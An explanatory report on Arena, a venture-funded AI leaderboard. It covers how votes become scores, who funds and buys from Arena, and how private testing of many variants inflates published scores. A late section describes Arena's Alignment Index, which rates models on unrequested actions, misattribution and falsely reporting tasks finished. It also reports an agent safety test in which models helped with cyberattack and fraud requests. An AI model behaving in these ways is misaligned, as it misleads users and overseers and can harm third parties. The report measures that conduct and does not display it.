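# Conflicts of interest at Arena, the venture-funded company that ranks AI models

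## How Arena turns votes into a ranking, and what a conflict of interest is

Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors to its website type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and Arena converts these choices into a score for each model. Companies that build AI models advertise their places in the ranking. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include these companies. Like credit rating agencies and publishers of university rankings long before it, Arena faces the question of how far it can take money from those it rates and still be believed.

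Researchers from Berkeley and other universities started the ranking in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. About a week later, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first table in *Chatbot Arena*, with nine models and 4,700 votes. By January 2024 the project had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, according to a conference paper with the same main title, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The project, by then known as LMArena, became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month, according to the investment-research site Sacra. It began selling its AI Evaluations service in September 2025 and is now called Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million in June 2026.

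### From a prompt to a score

Arena calls a single comparison a "battle". A user types a prompt on any subject, and the site shows answers from two models side by side without their names. The user votes for one. Chiang and colleagues also describe buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and a user who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models before choosing. After the vote the site reveals the names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws new models for the next prompt. Votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the ranking, as Arena's *FAQ* explains, so a voter has little chance to reward a favourite brand.

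A plain count of wins would mislead, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. The method gives each model one number, its Arena score, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

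Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/(1 + 0.75) is about 0.57, so A should win roughly 57 of every 100 battles against B. With a 100-point lead, A should win about 64, and with a 200-point lead, about 76.

A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. The 400 in the formula and the 1,000 points that Arena adds to every score only bring the numbers into the range familiar from chess ratings. A score of 1500 is therefore meaningful only in terms of how far it is above or below other models' scores.

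Laboratories and journalists still call these numbers "Elo" scores, after the chess system the project used at first. Elo ratings change after every game, so recent games weigh more. That suits a chess player who improves, but a released model mostly stays the same. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the project, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of the votes. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

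Arena lists hundreds of models, so most pairs will seldom or never meet in a battle, but the formula can still compare them. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, the formula puts A 100 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 64% of battles between them, even if there have been none. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for this inference. Preferences must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A chain of battles must connect every model to every other, and the battles must be a fair sample of how each model performs. Choices by Arena or by a provider (a company or group that submits models) can most easily violate the last condition.

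### How sure the scores are

Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which votes came in. The rows below are from Arena's text ranking on 18 November 2026, in a version that leaves out ties.

| Place | Provider | Score | Votes | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1550 ± 13 | 3,309 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1547 ± 7 | 15,792 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1533 ± 8 | 9,426 | 1 to 7 |
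| 23 | OpenAI | 1500 ± 5 | 33,159 | 12 to 31 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1499 ± 13 | 2,974 | 9 to 48 |

The last column shows each model's best and worst possible places, which Arena calls the rank spread. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit. Google's leading model could have a true score as low as 1537 and Meta's could have one as high as 1541, so the leader might be third.

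A rough calculation shows where a figure like ±13 comes from. After n battles against equal opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. When two models are nearly equal, a one-point difference in score changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval of about ±680/√n points. That is ±12 points at 3,000 votes and ±22 at 1,000, the fewest votes Arena accepts for a listing. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes. Arena's actual intervals are somewhat wider, partly because the opponents' scores are also estimates.

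First place leads 23rd by 50 points, which corresponds to a 57% win rate in battles that produce a winner. Scores at the top are close enough that a small change can move a model many places. The interval accounts only for random variation in the votes. If someone chose which results to publish or which votes to keep, the resulting error could be larger than the interval, and the interval would not reflect it.

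### What Arena's staff still decide

Users cast the votes, but Arena's staff decide a good deal about what the votes add up to.

Arena's staff decide which models enter the ranking. The company's written policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a model to be generally available to the public and to collect at least 1,000 votes, "typically more", until its rating settles. Staff also decide what counts as one model. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them in December 2023, the older version was rated 1201 and the newer 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opposing models had changed in between.

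Arena decides how often each model appears. Under its policy, the odds are typically uniform, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". In a 2025 post, LMArena wrote that it showed new models and top-voted models more often. To offset this, the ranking calculation gives less weight to votes from common pairings. If one pairing comes up twice as often as another, each of its votes counts half as much. This keeps uneven sampling from distorting the scores, provided the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, but a rarely shown model still has a wide confidence interval because it has few votes.

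Arena also chooses which models to retire. It may retire one because the public can no longer use it, because its maker has released a successor, or because several providers offer something cheaper and better. A retired model collects no more votes, so the comparisons linking it to other models get older.

Arena also decides which votes to discard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a step in July 2025 that thins out very common prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried to make a model identify itself, which affects less than 4% of votes. A filter from September 2025 drops users whose voting looks statistically anomalous. Each filter has a sensible purpose but depends on a threshold that somebody picked, and that choice can change the order of neighbouring models when only two or three points separate them.

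Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for answer length and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in style between two answers. This term estimates how much style affects votes in general, and a model's score leaves that effect out. But a clear list may be part of what makes an answer good, and no one can determine statistically where presentation ends and substance begins. In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted score the default for its ranking of search models, saying that style works differently there.

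Finally, staff decide which categories exist, and each new category gives some provider another first place to announce. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert ranking, built from the 5.5% of prompts it judged most demanding, and eight rankings by occupation.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made the ranking code public, and Arena releases some of its votes, so anyone can repeat the calculation on the released data. Doing so does not test earlier choices, such as which votes to drop and which models to show.

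### Why a place in the ranking is worth having

These decisions matter because companies and the press use the ranking. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, its announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, gave the model's top place on Arena as the first result, with a "breakthrough score" of 1501. Fortune (2025) put the same figure first in its list of numbers about the model. VentureBeat reported that the score was preliminary and came from votes before the release, and that xAI's Grok 4.1 had appeared only hours earlier with 1484. The 17-point lead let Google claim first place, though by the formula it means winning 52% of battles, a difference hardly any user would notice in daily work.

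Some news outlets report changes in the ranking as news. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on a Chinese technology site, led its 23 November issue with Google's Gemini 4 Neon taking third place with 1513 points. Gemini pushed a Meta model with 1511 points down to fourth. The column warns that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, but its headline still reports Gemini's place.

The evidence on funding is weaker. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, wrote that "billions of dollars of investment are now being evaluated based on those scores". He is an informed observer, but he named no investor or deal to support this opinion. LMArena claimed in 2025 that users' votes had changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release. The company has an obvious reason to say so, though Google's choice of opening figure suggests that the claim is at least partly true.

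### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone trusted to make a judgement also has a second interest that could bias it, whether or not it does. Arena's first duty is to rank models accurately, but it also earns income from laboratories that care where their models rank. It therefore has a conflict of interest even if it ranks every model honestly.

A conflict of interest need not involve money. Vicuna topped the first table, in May 2023, and the group that built Vicuna also ran the ranking. It led the runner-up by 87 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 62%. The group had a conflict of interest even though voters did not know which model they were judging and there is no sign that the group tilted the result. Arena's critics can have conflicts too. Several people who work at Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks, co-wrote *The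 Leaderboard Illusion*, and the paper discloses this.

Bias is different from a conflict of interest and can arise without one. In the spring of 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added corrections for both. Honest error is different from both bias and conflict of interest. In 2023, LMSYS admitted that its early confidence intervals had been too wide because it had reused a set of samples unsuited to the purpose. That mistake favoured no particular provider.

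To prove that payment biases the ranking, an investigator would have to show that customers' models rank higher than the same users would have placed them under rules that ignored who pays. A suspicious-looking decision is far from enough. On 30 September 2026, for instance, Arena changed one of the measures in its ranking of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The old measure, steerability, gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction. The new one also gives credit for getting things right the first time. Arena explained to "the community and our customers" that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage.

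The change looks right, because a model that makes no mistake should not score below one that makes a mistake and fixes it. It also helped the newest models from the leading laboratories, and Arena seeks laboratories as customers. A ranker with no financial stake might well have made the same change, so the decision alone cannot show whether customers influenced it.

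## Who pays Arena and who owns it

The technology news site TechCrunch described the companies that Arena ranks as Arena's "backers" in *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, the text for a March 2026 podcast episode. The word could mean that these companies own part of Arena, which would give them a lasting claim on it and perhaps a say in running it, or only that they buy its services. The public record supports the second meaning, because several ranked laboratories are customers and none is a known shareholder. But some of Arena's shareholders have also invested in laboratories that Arena ranks.

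### From sponsorship to venture capital

In its university years, the ranking depended on sponsors, including Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Before the company existed, Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants, according to interview notes for the Latent Space podcast episode *LMArena's $100M Vision*. *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026) names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the laboratories that gave the project access to their flagship models. A Google subsidiary was therefore supporting a ranking that included Google's models before Arena had a product to sell.

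When the founders announced the company in April 2025, LMArena said it had not "fully worked out the business model". It expected AI companies to pay for neutral evaluation that would help them develop models faster. Investors funded the company before it had settled the details.

| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Incorporation | | | |
| May 2025 | Seed round | $100 million | $600 million | a16z, UC Investments |
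| September 2025 | AI Evaluations goes on sale | | | |
| January 2026 | Series A | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| June 2026 | Annualised revenue of $100 million announced | | | |
| October 2026 | Series B | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

UC Investments manages money for the University of California, and the other lead investors are venture capital firms. In LMArena's announcement of the seed round, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, one of those firms, described the record of users' votes as "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" and said that leading laboratories already relied on it to improve their products.

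### Why $100 million a year is not a year's revenue

The $100 million that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, announced in *$100M in eight months* is a run rate, which is sales over a short recent period scaled up to a year. Latent Space converted the earlier figure of $30 million a year to $2.5 million a month, and the new figure works out to about $8.3 million a month. If monthly sales grew by a constant percentage between December 2025 and June 2026, Arena took in roughly $32 million in the first half of 2026.

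Arena's customers pay for what they use, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch, and the technology site The Next Web pointed out that the income is therefore not recurring in the usual sense. A laboratory might buy a lot of testing before a launch and very little afterwards. Sacra's *Revenue Tied to Lab Testing Cycles* makes the same point about spending from quarter to quarter. Multiplying one month's revenue by twelve therefore gives a less reliable annual figure for Arena than for a subscription company, most of whose customers will pay again the next month.

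Investors have also used these terms loosely. Felicis wrote in its Series A announcement that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million "in revenue by year-end". But AI Evaluations went on sale only on 16 September 2025, and even if it had sold at December's pace from the first day, it would have earned less than $9 million by the end of the year. Felicis was almost certainly quoting a run rate too, unless customers had paid large sums in advance.

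Arena's funding has come mostly from venture capital rather than from the laboratories it ranks. Investors have put in $450 million over three rounds, while customers had paid about $40 million by the end of June 2026, on the rough figures above. Laboratories matter mainly because of their effect on Arena's valuation. Investors valued Arena at 57 times its annualised revenue in January and about 31 times in October. Those valuations make sense only if sales keep growing, and laboratories are the best-documented buyers.

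### What a customer gets, and what stays free

When LMArena launched AI Evaluations, it offered customers detailed evaluations based on users' feedback, representative samples of that feedback so that they could check the results, and a contract committing the company to delivery dates. According to Sacra's *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, customers buy a volume of battles, votes and prompts. A laboratory might learn, for example, that its new model wins on programming questions but loses on legal ones, and read some of the conversations in which it lost.

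Arena's customers seem to buy its feedback mainly to improve their models. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human work for training models. A laboratory that pays for good feedback and uses it well should rise in the ranking, because users will prefer its next model. Paying customers could therefore outrank non-customers even if nobody at Arena favoured them, so a simple comparison of the two groups would not show whether the ranking is biased.

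Visitors can take part in battles and read the ranking for free. Since August 2026 Arena has been testing a daily credit allowance for use of its site, but battles in the text and code sections do not use credits. This exemption makes commercial sense because Arena needs users' unpaid votes for the analysis it sells to laboratories.

LMArena attached four commitments to the paid service:

- It would evaluate all models by the same community-driven method, whether commercial or open source, released or awaiting release.
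- It would always give a "sizable portion" of model sampling to publicly available and open-source models.
- It would keep key datasets and foundational research public.
- It would offer flexible pricing to open-weight projects (those whose model files anyone can download) and to non-profit institutions.

It also promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same fair method "regardless of any commercial interest". The promises are useful but loosely worded. Arena's policy quantifies the second by requiring that at least 20% of battles be between publicly available models only. The fourth implies that customers pay different prices, which Arena does not publish.

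### Does anonymous testing cost money?

Private testing means running an unreleased model on Arena under an anonymous label and giving the results only to its provider. Arena allowed this long before it offered the paid service. By April 2025 it had counted more than 300 such tests, and Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that it had no revenue at the time. Google tested an image model there in August 2025 under the codename "Nano-Banana", and OpenAI also tested GPT-5 under a codename, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Wanting revenue from the paid service cannot explain why Arena first allowed private testing, but it could be a reason to keep or expand it.

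It is unclear whether providers now pay for the tests themselves. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's written policy as of 30 April 2026, lets every provider test several variants before release, within the limits of Arena's system, and mentions no fee. Sacra's analysts, however, treat private testing as a paid service. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that the same laboratories "both pay for private pre release testing and compete on the public board", and its note on testing cycles says Arena's revenue rises when laboratories compare more variants.

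Both accounts could be right. Arena may run a basic test for free and charge for more votes, faster delivery or deeper analysis. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which predates the paid service, already gave a provider its model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. That overlaps a good deal with what AI Evaluations sells. The launch announcement also lists models "awaiting release" among those the service covers, so some pre-release work very probably falls under paid contracts. Public sources do not establish whether a provider can still get a free anonymous test, or how many variants it could test that way.

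The conflict of interest is more serious if Arena earns more for each additional model variant that a provider tests. Arena would then have a direct financial reason to let providers test many variants, even if it never tampered with a vote. Singh and colleagues most sharply criticised the practice of testing many variants and releasing the best.

### Customers and shareholders

Arena said in a January 2026 press release that it works with "leading AI labs and enterprises, including OpenAI, Google and xAI", and that it earns its revenue from paid evaluations for laboratories and enterprises (LMArena, 2026). The release does not call the three companies customers, but The Information, a business news site, does, and adds Microsoft. There is less evidence that Anthropic is a customer. TechCrunch asks in its episode text whether "taking money from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic" is a conflict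 of interest, but neither the release nor The Information's report names Anthropic as a customer.

No ranked laboratory appears among the named investors in any of the three rounds. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* lists a16z, The House Fund, LDVP, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed and Laude Ventures alongside the two lead investors in the Series A. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) adds Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital, Endeavor Catalyst, AMP PBC and QuantumLight for the Series B. Salesforce and Dell both sell AI products, so the later round brought in companies from the industry. The list for the seed round ends with "and others", so a laboratory could hold a small stake, though nothing suggests that one does.

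Arena shares investors with AI laboratories. Lightspeed, which co-led Arena's latest round, led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in March 2025, in which Salesforce Ventures also took part. Khosla Ventures, the other co-leader, invested in OpenAI in 2019. a16z invested in xAI in 2024 and led the first funding round of Thinking Machines, another model developer, in 2025. LMArena mentioned no such overlaps in its announcements of its first two rounds.

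An investor with money in both Arena and a laboratory gains if that laboratory ranks well but loses if people stop believing the ranking. Arena's shareholders have also backed rival laboratories, so they would not agree on which one to favour. How these pressures balance probably depends on the size of each stake, which outsiders mostly cannot see. The history of credit rating agencies offers better evidence on whether shareholders' interests affect ratings.

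Peter Deng, a general partner at Felicis, one of Arena's investors, joined the board as an observer, a role that normally lets him attend meetings but not vote. Lightspeed's *Arena* lists Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Arena, as its chairman. Stoica also co-founded the data company Databricks, which released a language model in 2024 that Arena ranked. He therefore has a more direct connection to a ranked company than most of the investors do, but discussions of Arena's funding seldom mention it.

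### Laboratories as suppliers and as recipients of data

Arena needs access to the laboratories' models to rank them. Sacra notes that Arena pays for this access and for computing power. The Information reported that the Series A would help pay for the computing power to run models for customers. Some of the money that Arena receives from laboratories and investors therefore probably goes to the laboratories as fees. If any provider gives Arena free or discounted access today, Arena has not published the terms.

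Arena depends on leading AI laboratories for early access to their unreleased models, and the chance to try these models draws visitors. A laboratory could threaten to withdraw that access, which is a reason for caution even if it has never paid Arena.

Providers also receive data from Arena. When it tests an unreleased model, Arena shares conversation data with the provider to help improve the model, after removing personal and sensitive information, according to its policy. Arena tells users that it shares their conversations in public research datasets and in "private evaluations with model providers". The public can read some of these conversations, but a provider gets conversations that show how people responded to its own unfinished model. Later sections cover how much such data can raise a model's score.

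Google has nearly all of these ties to Arena. Its subsidiary sponsored the university project, and Google itself supplies models, buys evaluations, has tested unreleased models on the site and advertises its place in the ranking. It is more than a customer, but calling it a "backer" is imprecise because it is not a known shareholder.

### Arena's defence

Arena's main answer is that no one can pay to have a model listed or removed. Web Directions' *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* summarises an interview in which Angelopoulos called the public ranking a "charity" and a loss leader, a service provided at a loss to attract paying business. Arena also promises to use the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", which means that no customer can pay to have a released model rated differently.

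Under a written rule, Arena will not pause or stop testing a publicly available model once it has started, and it will publish the score. This gives the defence some support, because a customer that expects a bad result cannot have the test called off if Arena follows the rule. The rule does not cover unreleased models, which a provider may withdraw at any time.

The founders also argue that the business depends on honesty. When they formed the company, they wrote that neutrality and the community's trust would "always be essential to the success of our business", and added that neutrality was their own choice as well as good strategy. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview with Angelopoulos, describes independence from the laboratories as the company's main protection against competitors. TechCrunch's episode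 text calls the founders' position "structural neutrality". Sacra's analysts agree that Arena's business "only works if buyers believe the public leaderboard cannot be bought".

Arena has some incentive to rank models fairly because its customers compete with one another. A laboratory that suspected Arena of favouring a rival would have good reason to complain loudly and take its money elsewhere. Arena would also have to hide any crude scheme of selling places from its employees and from researchers who recalculate the scores from released votes.

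Arena's defence works best against the accusation that it sells places in the ranking, but money could also influence the ranking less directly. Staff could keep a generous testing rule because customers value it, and sincerely believe that the rule improves the ranking. The argument from trust also assumes that outsiders would recognise a bias, which can be hard, as the change to Arena's steerability measure in September 2026 shows. Economists have modelled when reputation restrains a paid rater, and their results are less reassuring than Arena's argument.

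In February 2026 Arena also announced a programme that funds independent academic research on AI evaluation. The grants may well produce good work, but they create a small complication because some of the researchers best able to examine Arena could be receiving money from it.

### From counting votes to judging behaviour

Arena's defence is most convincing when users decide the result. Alongside its Series B in October 2026, Arena released an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how well their behaviour matches what people want from them. The index covered 27 models and about 90,000 user sessions. Arena wrote rubrics listing criteria for good and bad behaviour and had an AI model apply them to the sessions.

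IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes three kinds of conduct that the index covers: taking actions the user did not request, attributing words or facts to the wrong source, and falsely reporting that a task is finished, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

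There are good reasons for the change, because votes are the wrong way to answer some questions. A user who sees only a confident final message may vote for a model that lied about finishing the job, while a careful judge with access to the whole session might catch the lie.

But the change gives Arena's staff much more to decide. They must define what counts as an unrequested action, decide how serious it is compared with a false citation, and choose which AI model does the judging. Suppose a user asks a model to fix one error in a program and it also fixes a second. The extra repair could count as helpful initiative under one rubric and as overstepping under another. In a battle the user would decide by voting, but in the index the result depends on how Arena words the rubric, which can raise or lower the rank of a model that tends to take initiative. The choice of judge could also create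 a conflict of interest, because laboratories that Arena ranks make most of the models capable of judging.

OpenAI is a documented customer, and its models did well. That is weak evidence of favoritism, because the models may have behaved better and some model has to rank first. In the funding announcement, Arena argued that the world needs "a neutral third party" to check whether AI is safe in real use, and said it was taking on this role. This is a larger claim than the one Arena made when it counted votes, and users' choices are weaker support for it.

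Arena published a safety ranking for AI agents on 3 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a sealed environment without internet access, and other models graded whether the agent had helped. On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

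The safest model thus came from a company in which a16z, one of Arena's investors, also has money. The gap is wide enough that favouritism in the grading is unlikely to explain it, but the shared investor is a good reason for Arena to disclose its investors' holdings beside such results. The first edition also left out GPT, Claude, Gemini and other closed models, which are the main commercial models of Arena's best-documented customers. Arena has said that it will test closed models next, using the same method. Those results will be a better test of its independence, because a poor safety grade could harm a customer far more than losing a few points in a popularity ranking.

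### Does Arena also sell routing?

Arena has built Max, a router that chooses which AI model should answer each prompt. Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure* reports that Max learned from more than five million votes. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* describes Max and a related programming interface as ways of "routing production traffic", which means sending models real users' work outside any test.

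It is unclear whether Arena charges for routing. Its explanation of how it supports itself mentions only evaluations. Rankings affect a laboratory's sales indirectly, through reputation, but routing would let Arena direct work to particular laboratories. If Arena sells routing, or begins to, it will therefore have a new form of conflict, because it will be choosing which laboratories get business while also grading them and selling them advice on how to improve.

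### What Arena has not disclosed

Arena has published no breakdown of revenue by customer. Sacra estimates that its income is probably concentrated in a few large buyers, which is plausible because few laboratories can spend heavily on testing. Concentration matters because a company has much more to lose by offending a customer that brings in 30% of its revenue than one that brings in 1%.

Arena has also not published a full list of its customers, the dates they began paying, its prices, or each investor's share of the company. A dated customer list would be the most useful, because researchers could check whether a laboratory's models began to beat their predicted scores after it became a customer, and whether they improved equally on tests that Arena does not run. A rise only on Arena would help investigators decide which customers to examine, but it would not prove favouritism, since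 a customer might have learned to please Arena's voters in particular.

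## How much private testing and extra data can raise a score

A provider that tests several versions of a model on Arena before release can raise its published score in three ways. It can publish the score that chance raised the most. It can learn which version Arena's users prefer and release that one. It can also train later models on the conversations it collects, so that they suit those users better. The gain from luck shrinks as more people vote. The other two gains last, and whether they distort the ranking depends on what a reader thinks it measures.

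### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a provider submits two copies of one model under different labels. Each measured score is equally likely to be above or below the model's true score. Both are too low a quarter of the time, so the higher of the two is too high three times out of four. With 27 copies, the chance that all of them score too low is about 1 in 134 million. A provider that practises selective disclosure, publishing only its best result, will therefore nearly always publish too high a score, even if every vote is honest.

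Singh and colleagues prove the general case. Let F(x) be the chance that a single measured score falls below x. The chance that N independent scores all fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless the outcome is certain. The best of N scores is therefore likelier to be high than a single score is. The proof works for errors of any shape, but putting a number on the gain requires an assumption about them. If they follow a bell curve, then for identical copies:

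expected lead of the best score = c × standard error

The multiplier c depends only on the number of copies. It is 0.56 for 2 copies, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few copies provide most of the gain.

Against equal opponents, the standard error of an Arena score after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6 at 3,000. Singh and colleagues found that one provider tested 27 variants (versions it could choose to release) before making a single model public. If all 27 were identical and each had 1,000 votes, the highest score among them would be about 22 points too high on average. In the text ranking of November 2026, 50 points covered 22 places, so an error of that size could raise a model by nearly ten places.

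Real variants usually differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With a measurement error of 11 points, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, and the best of 27 variants leads the average by about 46 points. Differences in quality account for 20²/(20² + 11²), or 77%, of the variance in measured scores, and on average the same share of the lead is real. The released variant is therefore about 35 points better than the provider's average one, and the other 11 points of its lead are luck.

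The same calculation gives these expected leads, in points, for other numbers of variants:

| Variants tested | Identical, 1,000 votes each | Identical, 3,000 votes each | Differing, 1,000 votes each | Real part when variants differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 27 | 20 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 35 | 27 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 46 | 35 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 51 | 39 |

Luck adds less when the variants differ, because quality then mostly determines which one scores highest. Extending the test to 3,000 votes for each of the 27 differing variants cuts the expected luck from 11 points to 4, but raises the real gain from 35 to 38 because the provider chooses better. A longer private test therefore makes the published score more accurate and gives the provider a slightly larger lasting advantage.

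### The dispute over 100 points

This example assumes a 20-point spread, and the result depends heavily on that number. Arena and its critics disagreed in 2025 about how large the spread is.

Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose variants had true scores scattered around 1200. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they drew that many scores at random, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. The main text of their May 2025 version reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but an appendix reports 50 points from 20. More variants cannot produce a smaller gain in the same simulation, so at least one figure must be a mistake or a leftover from an earlier version.

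A gain of 50 points from testing 20 variants is easier to believe than a gain of 100 points from testing ten. The 100-point gain would require the variants' true scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the best and worst of the ten would typically be 200 points apart. That is a large gap for finished candidates from one laboratory. The 50-point gain requires a standard deviation of only 27 points.

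Singh, Nan and colleagues showed a simulation with two providers, rather than either number, in their slides for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper. One provider's models are weaker on average, but it tests several privately and publishes the best. The other submits one model without testing and ranks lower. The simulation illustrates the unequal chances without a headline number, but how often the weaker provider wins still depends on how much its variants differ.

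In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's team objected that the original simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model and that its result depended entirely on the spread its designers had chosen. The team also ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data and submitting the same model up to 50 times. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports that this raised the score by around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

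The two sides give similar estimates of how many points luck alone can add to a score. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the bell-curve calculation gives 14 points. Singh and colleagues give 18 in their appendix, using an approximation that runs high for numbers this small. Arena's estimate is lower, at 11, perhaps partly because ties make the scores less noisy. Nobody in this exchange showed that luck alone could add close to 100 points.

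In the technical note, Arena's figure of 11 points assumes at least 3,000 votes per model. But LMArena wrote in its reply that it had been announcing scores for privately tested models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. By the square-root formula, the figure would rise to about 13 points at 2,000 votes and 19 at 1,000, the current minimum for a listing.

If Arena counts votes from the start of testing, the luck in a test result fades from the score gradually as new votes come in. It would vanish at once if Arena used only votes cast after the model's public release. In the example of 27 identical variants, the winner's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes. The error would fall to about 7 points after 2,000 more votes and to about 2 points after 9,000 more. Luck therefore distorts a score most around the release, which is also when companies announce their places.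 Google claimed first place for Gemini 3 on a 17-point lead, about what the best of ten identical variants gains by luck at 1,000 votes. Gemini 3's score may have been based on many more votes, however, so this comparison doesn't show that its lead came from luck.

The deeper disagreement is about variants that actually differ in quality. Singh and colleagues call the best variant's entire lead "selection bias", and point out that when variants differ, this lead remains no matter how many votes Arena collects. In its note, Arena accuses them of confusing luck with the choice of a better model, and argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

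Arena is right that the lasting part of the increase is not an error. If users prefer a provider's released variant by 35 points, the ranking should show that, and a customer choosing between two released models loses nothing. But suppose two laboratories build equally good models on average, and one tests 27 variants on Arena while the other has to guess which of its variants users will like. The first can expect a lasting lead of about 35 points, which would mislead a reader who treats the ranking as a measure of the laboratories' general ability. The fairness of private testing therefore depends on whether every provider had the same opportunity to do it, which audits of Arena's data can help to answer.

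### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025 researchers at Cohere, where several of Arena's critics work, tried the practice on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that can interpret images, without telling Arena that they were the same. They used only two copies to limit the demand on voters' time. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

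LMArena answered that the critics had left out the confidence intervals. It reported scores of 1069 ± 27 for the higher-scoring copy and 1054 for the lower, with an interval extending 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The intervals overlap widely, so LMArena saw no evidence that the copies differed in performance.

Cohere submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1052, so it knew that the gap came from chance. The confidence intervals correspond to standard errors of about 14 and 10 points, which give the gap between two such scores a standard deviation of about 17 points. A 17-point gap is therefore ordinary, but a provider can still benefit from it. Publishing the higher score gains 8.5 points over the average of the two. With errors of this size, a provider that always publishes the higher of two identical copies' scores will gain about 7 points on average.

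A provider can gain by choosing its highest-scoring variant even when the variants' confidence intervals overlap, because a confidence interval is reliable only for a score that nobody picked for being high. If the provider names its variant in advance, a 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time. If it picks the best of 27 identical variants after seeing the results, the true score will be below the entire interval about half the time.

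Cohere also tested two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were final candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some of the company's internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. If their standard errors were like those of the smaller model, identical copies would differ by 38 points or more only about once in 40 tries, so some of the gap is probably real. It is hard to tell how much from a single pair, especially as Singh and colleagues present the two scores as extremes. Still, a 20-point spread between a laboratory's candidates looks reasonable given this result, which doesn't support a spread of 65.

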